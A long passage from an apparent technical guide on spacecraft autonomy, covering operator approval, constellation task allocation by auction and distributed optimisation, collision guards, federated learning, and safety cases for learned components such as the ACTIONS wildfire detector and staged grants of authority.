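Too many approval requests leave the operator too little time to check each one. If the servicer requests ten approvals during a twelve-minute pass and a proper check takes three minutes, the operator can properly check only four. The team should require approval at the few points where a refusal would change the outcome, such as leaving the holding point.

The team should also decide what the spacecraft does when ground control doesn't reply. For a reversible action, the spacecraft can announce its plan and proceed unless ground control objects. For docking or a large burn, it should wait for ground control to agree. If it can't wait, the team should not describe the arrangement as human approval.

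When an AI performs well, people may review its work less carefully. Suppose planning a drive takes four hours, three to draw the route and one to check it. AI could halve the total by cutting the drawing to one hour and keeping the one-hour check. But after fifty good routes, reviewers may spend only ten minutes checking. Anthropic lists less time spent on training as a benefit of AI planning, but planners who have drawn few routes themselves may be worse at noticing a bad one.

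A team can measure how often operators catch faulty plans by mixing 20 of them with ordinary plans in a training system that cannot send commands, then counting how many the operators reject. If they reject 12, the team should assume in its safety calculation that operators miss about 40 per cent of such faults, and more if real faults are harder to see. Having people plan some routes without seeing the AI's version would preserve their skill and give the team plans to compare with the AI's.

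Operators also need to know what the machine will do next. At the longest Mars delay, a rover moving at 4 centimetres a second may be 58 metres beyond the position on the operator's screen. The display should therefore show the current goal, the next planned action, the active limits and the events that would change the plan. A preview from the ground copy of the planner also helps if the copy has the same software and data as the spacecraft. If the preview differs from the spacecraft's plan, the operator should find out why before approving anything difficult to reverse.

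The Air Force Research Laboratory built an interface for STARS that lets operators attach preferences when they delegate control, but a preference is useful only if they can predict its effect. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) proposes rating readiness and trust on separate scales. This makes sense because operators may ignore a well-tested system they find confusing, or rely on a poorly tested one that has behaved well for a month. Before handing over another decision, the team should ask operators to predict how the system will respond to unfamiliar situations and compare their answers with what it does.

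## Coordinating many spacecraft under central command

The coastal satellite passes over its strait only a few times a day, so an operator who wants hourly pictures needs a constellation. A planner, on the ground or in orbit, must then assign targets to satellites and revise the plan when clouds move in or a satellite fails. The satellites can also collide with each other, even if each one passes its own safety checks.

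### Three ways to share out the work

In centralized planning, each satellite reports its position, battery charge and free memory to a program on the ground, which works out one schedule for the whole constellation and sends each satellite its part. In fully distributed planning, the satellites settle the schedule among themselves by radio. In a mixed arrangement, central command sets goals and limits for each group of satellites, and the group's members allocate the tasks.

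With 108 satellites and a central planner, each satellite sends one report and receives one schedule, for a total of 216 messages, all through ground stations. If every satellite instead sends a message to every other, one round takes 108 × 107 = 11,556 messages, and reaching agreement usually takes several rounds. Dividing the satellites into nine groups of 12, with messages only within each group, reduces this to 9 × 12 × 11 = 1,188 messages per round, plus a few to and from the ground.

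| | Central planner | Fully distributed | Central goals, local allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message load | Low, but all through ground links | High, in repeated rounds between satellites | Moderate, mostly within groups |
| Reaction time | The wait for a contact plus planning time | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes within the limits, a contact to change them |
| Quality of the plan | Best, if the reports are still current | Often lower, depending on the method and the links | Good within a group, but can miss trades between groups |
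| A link fails | The satellite follows its old schedule | Separated satellites may do the same task twice | The group works on until its goals expire |
| A member fails | Its tasks wait until the ground replans | The others can take over its tasks | Its group can take over its tasks |

In *On-Orbit Space AI*, a survey of AI for constellations, Wang (2026) rates the extremes similarly, based on judgement rather than measurement. Ground-based AI has low fault tolerance but is the most mature arrangement and among the easiest to verify. Constellations that coordinate themselves have very high fault tolerance but are the hardest to verify.

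### An auction with three satellites and three targets

Satellites can divide tasks by auction. Each satellite bids the value it would add by taking a target, and the highest bidder gets that target. Suppose satellites A, B and C can each photograph one target in the next half hour. The scores are invented for this example and reflect each satellite's viewing angle and lighting.

| | Volcano | Port | Flood |
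|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 4 |

1. Each satellite bids for its best target and sends the bid to the others. A bids 9 for the volcano, B bids 8 for the volcano, and C, which scores 6 on the port, bids 6 for that.
2. A now holds the volcano and C holds the port. B looks for a target on which it can beat the current bid, and bids 7 for the port.
3. C has lost the port and cannot beat A's bid for the volcano, so it bids 4 for the flood.
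4. No new bids arrive, and the auction ends. The plan is worth 9 + 7 + 4 = 20, the most that any assignment could achieve.

The satellites also need a fixed rule for ties, such as giving the target to the lower-numbered satellite, so that they all record the same winner.

An auction doesn't always find the best plan. If A could score 8.5 on the port, the bidding would go as before. But giving the port to A and the volcano to B would be worth more, at 8.5 + 8 + 4 = 20.5. A central planner can find this swap because it compares whole plans.

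Now suppose the original scores apply, but B's bid for the port reaches C late. Because C receives nothing new in that round, it treats the auction as finished and keeps the port. B has also recorded itself as the winner, so both satellites photograph the port and neither photographs the flood. If only the better picture of the port counts, the plan is worth 9 + 7 = 16 instead of 20.

C can switch to the flood only if the bid arrives before it starts turning its camera. The team could require a satellite to act on a winning bid only after all the others have acknowledged it. B would then stay idle, and the plan would be worth 9 + 6 = 15. This is worse than taking the same photograph twice, so the rule makes little sense for cameras, but it does for manoeuvres, because two spacecraft that move to the same place can collide, while one that waits usually loses only time.

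In larger auctions, a bidder can win several targets, and the value of each may depend on the others. Niziolek, Draves and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion for Large Agile Constellations*, calculate a bid for target j as

bid = score(current targets plus j) − score(current targets)

A simple scheduler computes both scores by working out where the satellites would point at each moment. The auction may never settle if bids rise as a bidder adds targets, so the algorithm caps each new bid at the previous one. If the first target adds 4 points and the second would add 6, the bidder bids 4 for each.

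The original version of this algorithm waits for several rounds without messages before it stops. Niziolek and colleagues found that this took too long, so their bidders stop after one round without messages or after a set maximum number of rounds. One such silent round also misled C in the example. Their simulated links never lost a message, so the study does not show how often late or missing bids would cause conflicts.

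### Distributed constraint optimisation

In distributed constraint optimisation, all the satellites share one goal. Each satellite controls a yes-or-no choice for every picture it could take. Constraints rule out some combinations, such as two pictures at once or more data than the memory can hold. In *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations* (Zilberstein and Chien, 2026), the goal is to maximise the number of requests that at least one satellite fulfils.

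Finding the optimal schedule for a large constellation is impractical because there may be millions of scheduling choices. The D-NSS method uses the satellites' orbits to divide the requests among neighbourhoods. Each satellite drafts a schedule and sends its neighbours a list of the requests it covers. If w satellites have scheduled the same request, each keeps it with probability 1/w. With two satellites, there is a 50 per cent chance that exactly one keeps the request. Otherwise, they repeat the step in the next round.

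Zilberstein and Chien tested D-NSS on ten small simulated problems with 108 satellites and up to 1,000 requests. It fulfilled 0.14 percentage points fewer requests than the best possible plan and used 240 kilobytes of messages. A standard method that shares information across the whole constellation fulfilled 1.2 points fewer than the best plan and used about 10,460 kilobytes. Satellites that filled their schedules at random, without any messages, fulfilled 15 points fewer.

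Coordination helped much less in a second constellation, with 200 satellites and up to 500 requests. There, random schedules fell only 2.5 points short, compared with 1.9 for D-NSS. A team should therefore test a version without messages before building a complicated planner.

Satellites can also send fewer messages by not replanning after every change. In the simulations, each satellite estimated whether a new plan would let it fulfil more additional requests than it would miss while planning. When few requests changed, this reduced messages by 20 to 70 per cent, and the satellites fulfilled almost as many requests as when they replanned every time. NASA plans to demonstrate D-NSS on more than 60 spacecraft in its FAME mission, beginning in 2026.

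### Two measures of the same simulation

Niziolek and colleagues compared their auction with a central scheduler on 108 simulated satellites that tracked moving targets. They divided the satellites in each orbital plane into two teams, each with a commander that bid for targets. The central scheduler reached about half of the upper bound on utilisation, while the auction reached about a quarter. Yet the auction's overall score was within 1 per cent of the central scheduler's.

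Both results come from the same scenario but measure different things. Utilisation counts every sighting of a target, and its upper bound assumes each satellite can observe everything in its view at once. The overall score gives less credit for each repeated sighting. At most 64 targets were in view at any moment, so there were more satellites than targets. The auction lost many repeated sightings because only one team could own a target, and neighbouring teams did not aim at it even when they had a clear view.

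Two plans can differ greatly in utilisation but barely in score. Suppose, for example, that 80 sightings of ten targets are theoretically possible. A central plan observes each target four times, for a utilisation of 50 per cent, and a distributed plan observes each one twice, for 25 per cent. If the first sighting of each target is worth 1 point, the second 0.5 and any later one 0.005, the central plan scores 15.1 and the distributed plan 15.0. The distributed plan makes half as many sightings but scores only 0.7 per cent less.

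The right measure depends on the mission. One picture may be enough to confirm that a ship is in the strait. Tracking is harder because each satellite in the study measured only the direction to a target, so locating the target took at least two satellites. The system tracked 35 per cent of targets to within 5 kilometres with central scheduling and 19 per cent with the auction, although both versions combined their measurements in the same distributed way.

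The overall score was also a poor guide to the auction's progress. It stayed within 1 per cent of the central score throughout, even in early rounds when commanders still disagreed about who owned which target. They took about 57 rounds to resolve those conflicts. Niziolek and colleagues call the loss in score negligible but acknowledge that tracking got worse. Tracking is the better measure for a mission that has to follow moving ships.

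### What the Starling satellites decided together

NASA tested fully distributed planning in orbit on Starling, a group of four small satellites launched in July 2023. Its Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy software decided which GPS satellites each Starling satellite would receive signals from. GPS signals slow down as they pass through the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, and the delay indicates how many electrons lie along the path. The team limited how many signals each satellite could use, so the satellites had to divide the signals among themselves. They could cover as many GPS satellites as possible or concentrate on a region with unusually many electrons.

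Adams, Frank and colleagues explain in *Advancing Autonomy in Distributed Space Systems* that the satellites did this without an auction. Each one calculated the value of listening to each GPS satellite in view and sent these values to the others. Once a second, every satellite ran the same optimisation program on all the values to produce a plan for the whole group, then carried out its own part. If all the satellites have the same data, they arrive at the same plan without negotiating.

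*Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results* (Miller, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reports that only three of the four spacecraft took part, because a hardware fault kept Starling-1 from receiving the necessary software update. In one period the team analysed, the three had identical plans in 893 of 2,709 one-second cycles, or 33 per cent. They regained agreement in 2.04 seconds on average and 46 seconds at worst, well within the five-minute goal.

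The published average may understate how long the disagreements lasted. There were 1,816 cycles of disagreement, and 1,816 divided by 893 is about 2.03. Counting two agreeing cycles in a row as a disagreement of zero seconds would give almost exactly the published figure. If the team calculated it that way, a typical disagreement lasted longer than two seconds.

In one logged case, Starling-3's plan assigned GPS satellite 8 to Starling-4, while Starling-4's plan assigned it to Starling-3. If each had followed its own plan, neither would have listened to that satellite. One of the plans in that cycle also included a GPS satellite that was out of view. The software corrected this a second later, and the worst outcome would have been a lost measurement. However, a similar disagreement over which spacecraft should move out of the way could cause a collision.

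The experiment did not reduce the operators' work as much as NASA had hoped. Benz reports in *Starling CubeSat Swarm* that the experiment missed its target for reducing the number of commands. Adams and colleagues describe a rehearsal in which the team had to shift the timetable by 15 minutes. This took a lot of work because each satellite's timetable contained more than 300 commands, and the team had to write a tool to reschedule them.

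The extended mission gave the software control over some hardware. According to NASA, when a satellite detected a spike in electron density, it turned on its radio and sent the data to the others. The group then made a joint observation plan. The satellites also shared large files by splitting them into pieces; in the first mission, transfers of files above 50 kilobytes had been unreliable. NASA's account does not include figures for how often the satellites' plans agreed in these later tests. On the ground, NASA ran nearly a hundred tests in which flight computers simulated groups of satellites around the Moon.

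### The manoeuvres that Starling could not fly

ROMEO, a separate experiment, tried to keep the Starling satellites in formation automatically. Its software estimated each satellite's orbit, planned the thruster firings and generated the commands. Miller and colleagues describe a series of problems, including an error in how the navigation software converted between coordinate systems. The first plan called for a total change in speed of 4.56 metres per second, more than seven times the limit of 0.6.

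After the team switched to a different source of GPS data, the software produced plans that met all the limits. When the team then ran the process with the thruster commands blocked, it found that the software sent commands at the wrong times. The team therefore did not let ROMEO carry out any manoeuvres, and ground controllers kept the satellites in formation.

For the first mission, the flight paper and Benz both contradict NASA's claim, in an overview revised in March 2026, that ROMEO carried out manoeuvres from on board. Benz still lists coordinated planning and execution of manoeuvres among the gaps for groups of spacecraft. Starling is therefore good evidence that satellites can share out measurements among themselves, but not that they can safely fly in formation without ground control.

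### Where to train and run the models

An operator also has to choose where to train a constellation's learned components and where to run them. If both happen on the ground, satellites send down their data and wait for the results. Engineers can instead train and test one model on the ground, freeze it and send it to every satellite, which can then respond immediately.

In federated learning, each satellite trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the changes. A ground station or another satellite combines the copies, usually by averaging their weights. With three satellites, the new weights are

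θ = (n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ + n₃θ₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here θ₁ is the first satellite's set of weights, and n₁ is the number of images on which it trained. For a small network, sending weights instead of observations saves a lot of bandwidth. A network the size of Astrobee's, with 288,000 weights of four bytes each, takes up 1.15 megabytes, while one observation in Zilberstein and Chien's simulations averages 50 megabytes.

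The averaged model can work poorly for some satellites. If one satellite trains on 900 images of open sea and another on 100 of ice, the sea images count nine times as much, and the shared model may miss ships near ice. Wang also warns that intermittent contact makes some updates out of date by the time they arrive. The main difficulty for assurance is that every round of averaging creates an untested model. One compromised satellite could also spread a harmful update to the rest.

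Help Net Security's *Rethinking AI security architectures beyond Earth* describes simulations of AI that protects satellites from cyberattacks. The centrally trained system reached the required accuracy about 13 times faster than the largest federated system. But once trained, it took longer to respond, and its delay grew as the researchers added satellites, while the federated system's delay stayed stable.

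Noam Schmitt, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that commercial operators are moving back towards central control, citing Amazon's ground-station service and similar arrangements involving Microsoft and Google. He attributes this to increased bandwidth on links to the ground and to the fewer hardware limits on computers on Earth. This is one researcher's view, and his examples mostly concern where companies process data and manage satellites, so they don't show that operators are taking urgent decisions away from spacecraft. An operator can train a model centrally and still run it on board, which keeps the response fast and leaves engineers only one model to test.

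### How safe spacecraft become unsafe together

A guard that protects one spacecraft usually relies on an assumption about the others. Suppose two servicers fly towards each other from 100 metres apart, each at 1.5 m/s, and each can brake at 0.02 m/s². Each needs 56.25 metres to stop. If each guard treats the other servicer as stationary, it calculates a margin of 43.75 metres and allows the approach. But together the servicers need 112.5 metres, so they can collide even though both guards work as designed.

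The team can fix this by allowing each servicer to use only half the gap. With 50 metres in which to stop, its greatest safe speed is

v = √(2 × 0.02 × 50) ≈ 1.4 m/s

compared with 2.0 m/s if it could use the whole gap.

Avoidance manoeuvres can conflict too. If two satellites on a collision course both climb by a kilometre, each has avoided the other's predicted path, but they are still on course to collide. Running identical software on every satellite doesn't prevent this, and may make them more likely to choose the same manoeuvre. The team therefore has to test the guards together. A fleet of 108 satellites has 5,778 pairs, and some conflicts involve three or more spacecraft.

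### Keeping the group safe

Central command can set limits that prevent such conflicts, and each spacecraft's guard can enforce them without waiting for the ground. For example, central command can reserve a region for each spacecraft. The gap between two regions has to allow for errors by both spacecraft. If each can misjudge its position by 5 metres and travel another 10 metres before its guard stops it, the regions must be at least 30 metres apart.

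As in STARS, each spacecraft's path should also stay clear of the others if its thrusters fail. Starling's second formation used such paths, called passive safety ellipses. They separated the satellites vertically and sideways as well as along the orbit, so drifting forwards or backwards was not enough to put one satellite in another's path.

Priority rules determine which spacecraft moves when two paths conflict. All the spacecraft have to reach the same answer, so the rules should use fixed facts, such as identification numbers, rather than fuel levels, which may have changed since the last message. NASA tested a shared service for coordinating these decisions with SpaceX, whose Starlink satellites also manoeuvre automatically. Operators submit their predicted trajectories, receive warnings of close approaches and can accept responsibility for moving. In the test, Starling accepted responsibility,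 then planned and carried out its own manoeuvre. In a later overview, NASA called the event a "conjunction simulation test", so it is better evidence for the procedure than for how the system would handle a real emergency.

A priority rule also has to cover a spacecraft that should move but doesn't. The other spacecraft could move instead if it receives no confirmation by a deadline. But the confirmation may only be late, and then both could move, so the rule should assign them different directions in advance.

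Central command can let spacecraft take turns in the same region by issuing permissions that expire. Suppose a servicer may stay near a client satellite until 12:20, leaving takes 4 minutes, and its clock may differ from central command's by up to 5 seconds. The servicer must start to leave by 12:16, and central command must not give the region to another spacecraft before 12:20:05. Even then, central command should first confirm that the servicer has left, because failed thrusters could have kept it there.

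For the same reason, the group should treat a silent member one way when dividing up work and another way when avoiding collisions. Zilberstein and Chien allow satellites to assume that a member is inactive if its message doesn't arrive in time, so others can take the pictures assigned to it. But the silent satellite is still in orbit. If its speed relative to the group is uncertain by 0.1 m/s, the uncertainty in its position grows by 60 metres in ten minutes, and the other guards should widen the area they avoid to match.

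Central command can keep a veto over manoeuvres that can wait. ROMEO's plans had to pass a collision check on the ground, and the software needed a "go" command before it could use the thrusters. The planned procedure left 24 hours between making a plan and sending its commands, which is acceptable for routine formation-keeping but too long for an emergency manoeuvre. Ground controllers should check all the spacecraft's plans together, because two plans can each pass a separate check and still conflict. Central command should also check any emergency manoeuvre it approves in advance against those of every neighbouring spacecraft.

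## Making the safety case and managing change after launch

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Someone has to judge whether the team's hazard analysis, proofs, test results and flight rules justify giving the AI control, and the safety case sets out the reasoning for that judgement.

### Claims, evidence and counter-evidence

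For the refuelling servicer, the top claim might be that the docking aid stays within its limit for unsafe contacts throughout its operating domain. Two smaller claims would support it, one about how often the network makes a dangerous error and one about how often the guard misses one. The evidence about the network could be 300 random simulated approaches without a dangerous error. That evidence depends on the assumption that simulated light resembles the light in orbit.

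Counter-evidence is anything that weakens the argument. Suppose a laboratory test confirms that low sunlight blinds the camera and the laser together. The 300 clean approaches are still valid evidence, but the claim about the guard loses its support, so the top claim no longer follows. The team must record the result in the safety case and either answer it or narrow the claim, for instance by forbidding approaches in that light.

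Engineers often draw the safety argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. Claims are at the top, evidence is at the bottom, and assumptions are attached to the claims that depend on them. A reviewer can then follow any claim down to the tests that support it.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's method for learned components is called AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

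1. Scoping: the team decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must help to meet.
2. Requirements: the team translates these into limits it can check on the network's output.
3. Data: the team specifies what the data must contain, collects it and checks it.
4. Learning: the team trains candidate networks, chooses one and records its reasons.
5. Verification: the team tests the chosen network on data the developers have not used.
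6. Deployment: the team installs the network in the system and checks that the safety requirements still hold.

The second stage is often the hardest. In the guidance's example, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing and locate them correctly. This becomes a requirement that the box the network draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

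At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template for one part of the argument. If something fails at a later stage, the team may have to go back to the data or even the requirements.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes the system's safety requirements are correct. A team using it for the docking aid would take the 15-centimetre limit as given and justify it elsewhere. The guidance also concentrates on supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to controllers trained by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as its example. The stages are harder to separate for these controllers because the reward function, which engineers write in the learning stage, also affects which situations the controller explores and therefore what data it learns from. The paper leaves a demonstration on a physical robot to future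 work.

### A safety case for detecting wildfires

In the ACTIONS project, researchers applied AMLAS to a wildfire detector meant for eight small satellites. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as the first fully developed safety case for a learned component. The network marks burning pixels in each image, and the satellite sends the fire's position to the ground as text. Sending 30 alerts takes 0.12 seconds, while sending 30 full images would take an entire eight-minute pass.

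The team identified two hazards. Emergency services might miss a fire, or they might send crews to a fire that doesn't exist and leave too few for a real one. The team set four system requirements and allocated three partly to the network. It didn't allocate the fourth, a warning within three hours of a fire starting, to the network because meeting it depends mainly on how often a satellite passes and how fast the message travels.

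| System requirement | Requirement on the network | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a fire to within 200 metres | Every marked point less than 6 pixels (180 metres) outside the fire | Met in the developers' tests, missed in one independent test for unknown reasons |
| Identify 95% of the active fires in the images | Identify 95% of fires above a set intensity | 99.2% in the developers' tests, at least 99.2% in simulated passes |
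| No more false alarms than the existing service | At most 52 false alarms a month | None in the developers' tests, between 0 and 96 in simulated passes |

The network also had to meet these limits across several land types, fire sizes, levels of cloud, seasons and times of day. The team excluded night, desert, open sea and fires less than 30 metres across.

The developers measured performance by comparing the network's marked area with the true one:

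score = area marked in both / area marked in either

The developers scored the burning pixels and the rest of the image separately, with 1 being a perfect match. They counted a missed fire if the first score fell below 0.3 and a false alarm if the second fell below 0.99.

The second threshold is too loose for the requirement. In a fire-free tile of 48 by 48 pixels, the network could mark 23 pixels as burning, an area of about two hectares, without the developers counting a false alarm. Yet the system is supposed to report fires as small as one pixel. The developers also chose both thresholds after analysing the scores, so their count of zero false alarms is weak evidence that the network would stay below 52 a month. The 99.2 per cent detection rate comes from eight misses in 1,000 tiles, so the true rate is lower if some of those tiles contained no fire.

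For the verification stage, people from another organisation collected images of places including New Zealand rainforest, North Dakota farmland and Greater Tokyo. They didn't tell the developers which images contained fires. The network failed on every urban image, with many false detections. The training labels may explain this, because they sometimes mark intense heat in cities as fire and nobody had corrected them by hand.

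Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the safety case should list urban areas as a limitation. Listing them wouldn't stop a satellite from sending false alerts about Tokyo, so the flight software would also have to block alerts from mapped urban areas. The fire service would then need another way to find fires there.

For the deployment stage, the team ran the detector in a hardware-in-the-loop simulation with real satellite images of Oregon. The team had no reliable record of which fires were burning when each image was taken, so they judged the detections by eye, at three levels of strictness. The most generous reading gave no false alarms, the moderate one 27 and the strictest 96. The team counted the first two results as within the monthly limit and the third as a marginal miss.

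This is too favourable. All 921 detections appear to come from a single simulated pass, and at the moderate reading, two such passes would produce 54 false alarms. The limit is also loose, because the team applied a national figure to Oregon alone. NASA's existing service, FIRMS, averages 52 false alarms among about 5,000 detections a month across the whole United States. That is about 1 per cent of detections, compared with about 3 per cent at the moderate reading.

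The network had not flown, and the team left the effect of later updates to future work. The safety case is still a useful model because a reader can find its weak points by tracing each claim to its evidence.

### Thales Alenia Space's link to the ECSS reviews

European space projects approve software through a series of ECSS reviews, which do not match the AMLAS stages. *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain* (Petrucci, 2025), a set of slides from Thales Alenia Space, proposes a method called Aerosafe to combine the two. The method places the AMLAS activities within the ECSS reviews and adds parts of the safety case, each with a stated level of confidence, to the documents a project delivers.

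The required work grows with the software's criticality. In category C, the team does basic testing and documentation. In category B, it also checks dataset quality, and independent engineers examine the model and its data. Category A adds formal verification, redundancy and monitoring after deployment. Independent checks of conventional software concentrate on requirements, design and code. For a neural network, they would also have to cover gaps in the data, manipulated inputs and radiation faults.

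Aerosafe's lowest level looks too weak. With a guard behind it, the docking network is category C, so Aerosafe would not require an independent check of the model. In ACTIONS, the independent images exposed the urban failures. Independent test data costs little compared with a spacecraft, and a team should use it in every category.

Category A has the opposite problem because engineers can formally verify only small networks. Petrucci acknowledges that formal verification takes a lot of resources. His slides put "mission-critical failure" in category A, whereas the ECSS handbook puts loss of the mission in category B, so a team would have to settle the definitions first. Aerosafe is still a proposal, and the slides don't apply it to a mission.

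### Overarching Properties and the runway

An approach from aviation specifies what a team must show and leaves the method open. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, apply it to a hypothetical aircraft that steers itself to the runway's centreline after touchdown. The FAA published the study, but it is not FAA policy. A product has to possess three Overarching Properties:

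- Intent: the written requirements correctly and completely describe what the users want.
- Correctness: the product meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is difficult to show for a neural network because engineers can't identify which weights the requirements call for. Paul and colleagues instead have the team list every way the network could contribute to an accident. The list includes mistakes on unfamiliar images, which are normal for a network but could send the aircraft off the runway. The team must then counter each item with a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output. The argument works only if the list is complete, which the researchers concede is hard to prove.

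In their design, three cameras feed three networks, and the flight computer signals a failure if all three outputs disagree for ten cycles in a row. Like triple voting, this check would miss an error that the networks share, such as misjudging a dark runway in the same way. At night, the mean squared error of the network they studied was four to six times its daytime values. Its training images came only from a simulated camera on the right wing, although the design also has cameras on the nose and left wing. The researchers offer the three-way comparison only as a simple illustration, and a real project would also need a different kind of sensor.

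A team could use AMLAS to produce the evidence and use the three properties to check whether anything is missing. Both mainly cover networks trained before use.

### When a safety case becomes advocacy

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to fly, so they may start from the conclusion that it is safe and gather support for it. The resulting tree of claims can look complete even if nobody has searched for evidence against it.

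In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a conventional aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's independent review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers, and that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long.

Supporters of safety cases reply that someone other than the author has to try to break the argument. This reviewer looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. "The simulator doesn't model dirty lenses" is a defeater for the docking network's 300 successful approaches. The team keeps each defeater in the safety case, along with the answer to it. If the team can't answer one, it has to narrow the claim or delay the flight. Paul and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used defeaters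 to examine arguments about three learned systems.

ACTIONS supports this reply. The developers' tests had found no false alarms, but outsiders looking for realistic ways to make the network fail soon found many. Still, reviewers can't raise doubts that none of them think of, and a project team under schedule pressure can ignore the doubts they do raise. Reviewers should therefore report to someone outside the project and have the power to withhold approval.

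### Granting authority in steps

Even a well-reviewed safety case depends mostly on evidence gathered on the ground. Operators can gather evidence from flight at little risk by giving the AI authority in four steps: shadow mode, advice, action subject to veto, and action within limits. This offers a way out of the deadlock that Hobbs and colleagues call the trust gap.

The wildfire satellites could follow the steps below. The numbers are illustrative, and a project would derive its own from its hazards.

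| Step | What happens to an alert | Condition for moving up | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The ground stores it and nobody acts on it | At most 3 of 153 confirmed fires missed, and at most 3 of 153 alerts false | – |
| Advice | An analyst checks it before telling the fire service | None of 300 alerts false, and every check finished within ten minutes | 3 or more misses in a group of 20 confirmed fires |
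| Action with veto | The system forwards it after ten minutes unless an analyst stops it | None of a further 300 alerts false, whether or not an analyst stopped it | As above, or one false alert that sends out a crew |
| Action within limits | The system forwards it at once, but only from approved areas | – | As above, or any alert forwarded from outside those areas |

These conditions come from the same reasoning as the failure-free formula. A network that missed more than 5 per cent of fires would have less than a 5 per cent chance of missing three or fewer out of 153. The fires must be separate and spread over the approved land types and seasons. Ground operators can identify missed fires by comparing the network's detections with those of other services, and the ACTIONS design already includes such comparisons.

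The condition for moving back uses fewer fires so that operators can respond quickly. A network that still misses 5 per cent of fires would trigger it in about 8 per cent of groups of 20, and one whose miss rate has risen to 20 per cent would trigger it in 79 per cent. Needless demotions take up some of the analysts' time, but a failing network with full authority could lead to deaths. For the same reason, the software or any single operator should be able to move the AI back, while moving it up should require the independent reviewers' agreement.

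An AI that moves hardware needs an extra step, because shadow mode, which AstroForge plans for its Solo software, is not a closed-loop test. The servicer could hold its distance at 20 metres and use the network's measurements only to correct its sideways position. A 30-centimetre error would be harmless there, and the team would see how the network behaves when its own output moves the spacecraft. The network should guide an approach only after this test, at first with an operator ready to order a retreat. If the link is too slow for the operator to intervene, the team should instead limit the distance the servicer may cover on its own.

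### Which evidence a change undermines

A safety case describes a particular network on particular hardware in stated conditions. If any of these changes, the team has to work out which claims no longer have support.

| Change | What the team can keep | What the team must renew | Authority afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Hazards and requirements, if the task is the same | Verification, closed-loop and timing tests, the guard's miss rate, and the data checks if the data changed | Shadow mode |
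| Ageing sensor | Hazards, requirements and the training record | The match between test images and current images, and verification on worn images | Advice or a narrower domain until the tests pass |
| New operating conditions | Results for the old conditions | Everything from the hazard analysis onwards, for the new conditions | Unchanged in the old domain, shadow mode in the new one |
| Onboard learning | Hazards and requirements | Everything required for new weights, plus checks of the data gathered on board | Unchanged for the approved network, shadow mode for the learning copy |

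New weights can fix old errors and introduce new ones. If a network fails on 20 of 1,000 test images and its replacement fails on 12, ten of those 12 may be images that the old network handled correctly. The team should therefore compare the two networks' results image by image. It also needs new verification data. For example, if the ACTIONS developers retrained their network because it failed in Tokyo, they would need to use other cities for an independent test.

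The team must also retest the docking guard, even if nobody has changed it, because its miss rate applies to the old network's dangerous errors. If the new network makes most of its errors in low sunlight, when the laser is also weak, the guard will miss a larger share of them.

As a sensor ages, its images become less like the test data, even though the network's weights haven't changed. The spacecraft can photograph a familiar object, such as the Moon, every month so that engineers can measure the change. If the camera has lost 20 per cent of its sensitivity, they can dim the verification images to match and rerun the tests. Correcting the brightness in software would also require new tests, because Paul and colleagues require the same image processing in development, verification and flight. They also place a filter in front of the network to block images unlike the training data. Such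 a filter may block more images as the camera ages, and the docking guard would treat each blocked image as a missing measurement and order a retreat.

**New operating conditions** can make the requirements wrong. The ACTIONS network is meant for worldwide use, but its safety case considers only Oregon. In another country, the existing fire service might have a different false-alarm rate, and crews might have no second source to confirm an alert. Similarly, a servicer sent to a new model of satellite needs a new hazard analysis because the solar panels may be closer to the port.

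With **onboard learning**, the safest arrangement is to let a copy of the network learn while the approved version stays frozen and in control. At intervals, the spacecraft freezes the copy and sends its weights to the ground, where engineers treat it like any other update. They also have to check the data it trained on. If a wildfire network trained on its own alerts, every false alarm would be labeled as a confirmed fire, and the network would become more likely to repeat the mistake.

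Some missions can't wait for instructions from the ground. In those cases, the team can let the software adjust only a few numbers, within ranges the team tested before launch, such as a brightness factor between 0.8 and 1.2. The software should never be allowed to adjust the guard's limits.

### Returning to the previous version

The team should rehearse switching back to the old network, first on the ground and then on the spacecraft, before giving a new one any authority. The spacecraft should switch versions only where it can safely wait, such as at the servicer's holding point. If the new network fails during an approach, the guard should command a retreat and leave the switch for later.

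To roll back an update, the team has to restore everything that changed with the weights, including image corrections, thresholds and data formats. Suppose an update switches a docking network's offsets from centimetres to millimetres and changes the controller to match. If the spacecraft then restores only the old network, the controller will read a 10-centimetre offset as 1 centimetre.

The old version may no longer be safe either. If the team retrained the network because the camera had aged, the old weights were trained on images unlike those the camera now produces. Each time the team renews the evidence for the new version, it should also test the old one on current images. If the old version fails that test, the spacecraft should fall back on conventional control or stop the activity that needs the network.
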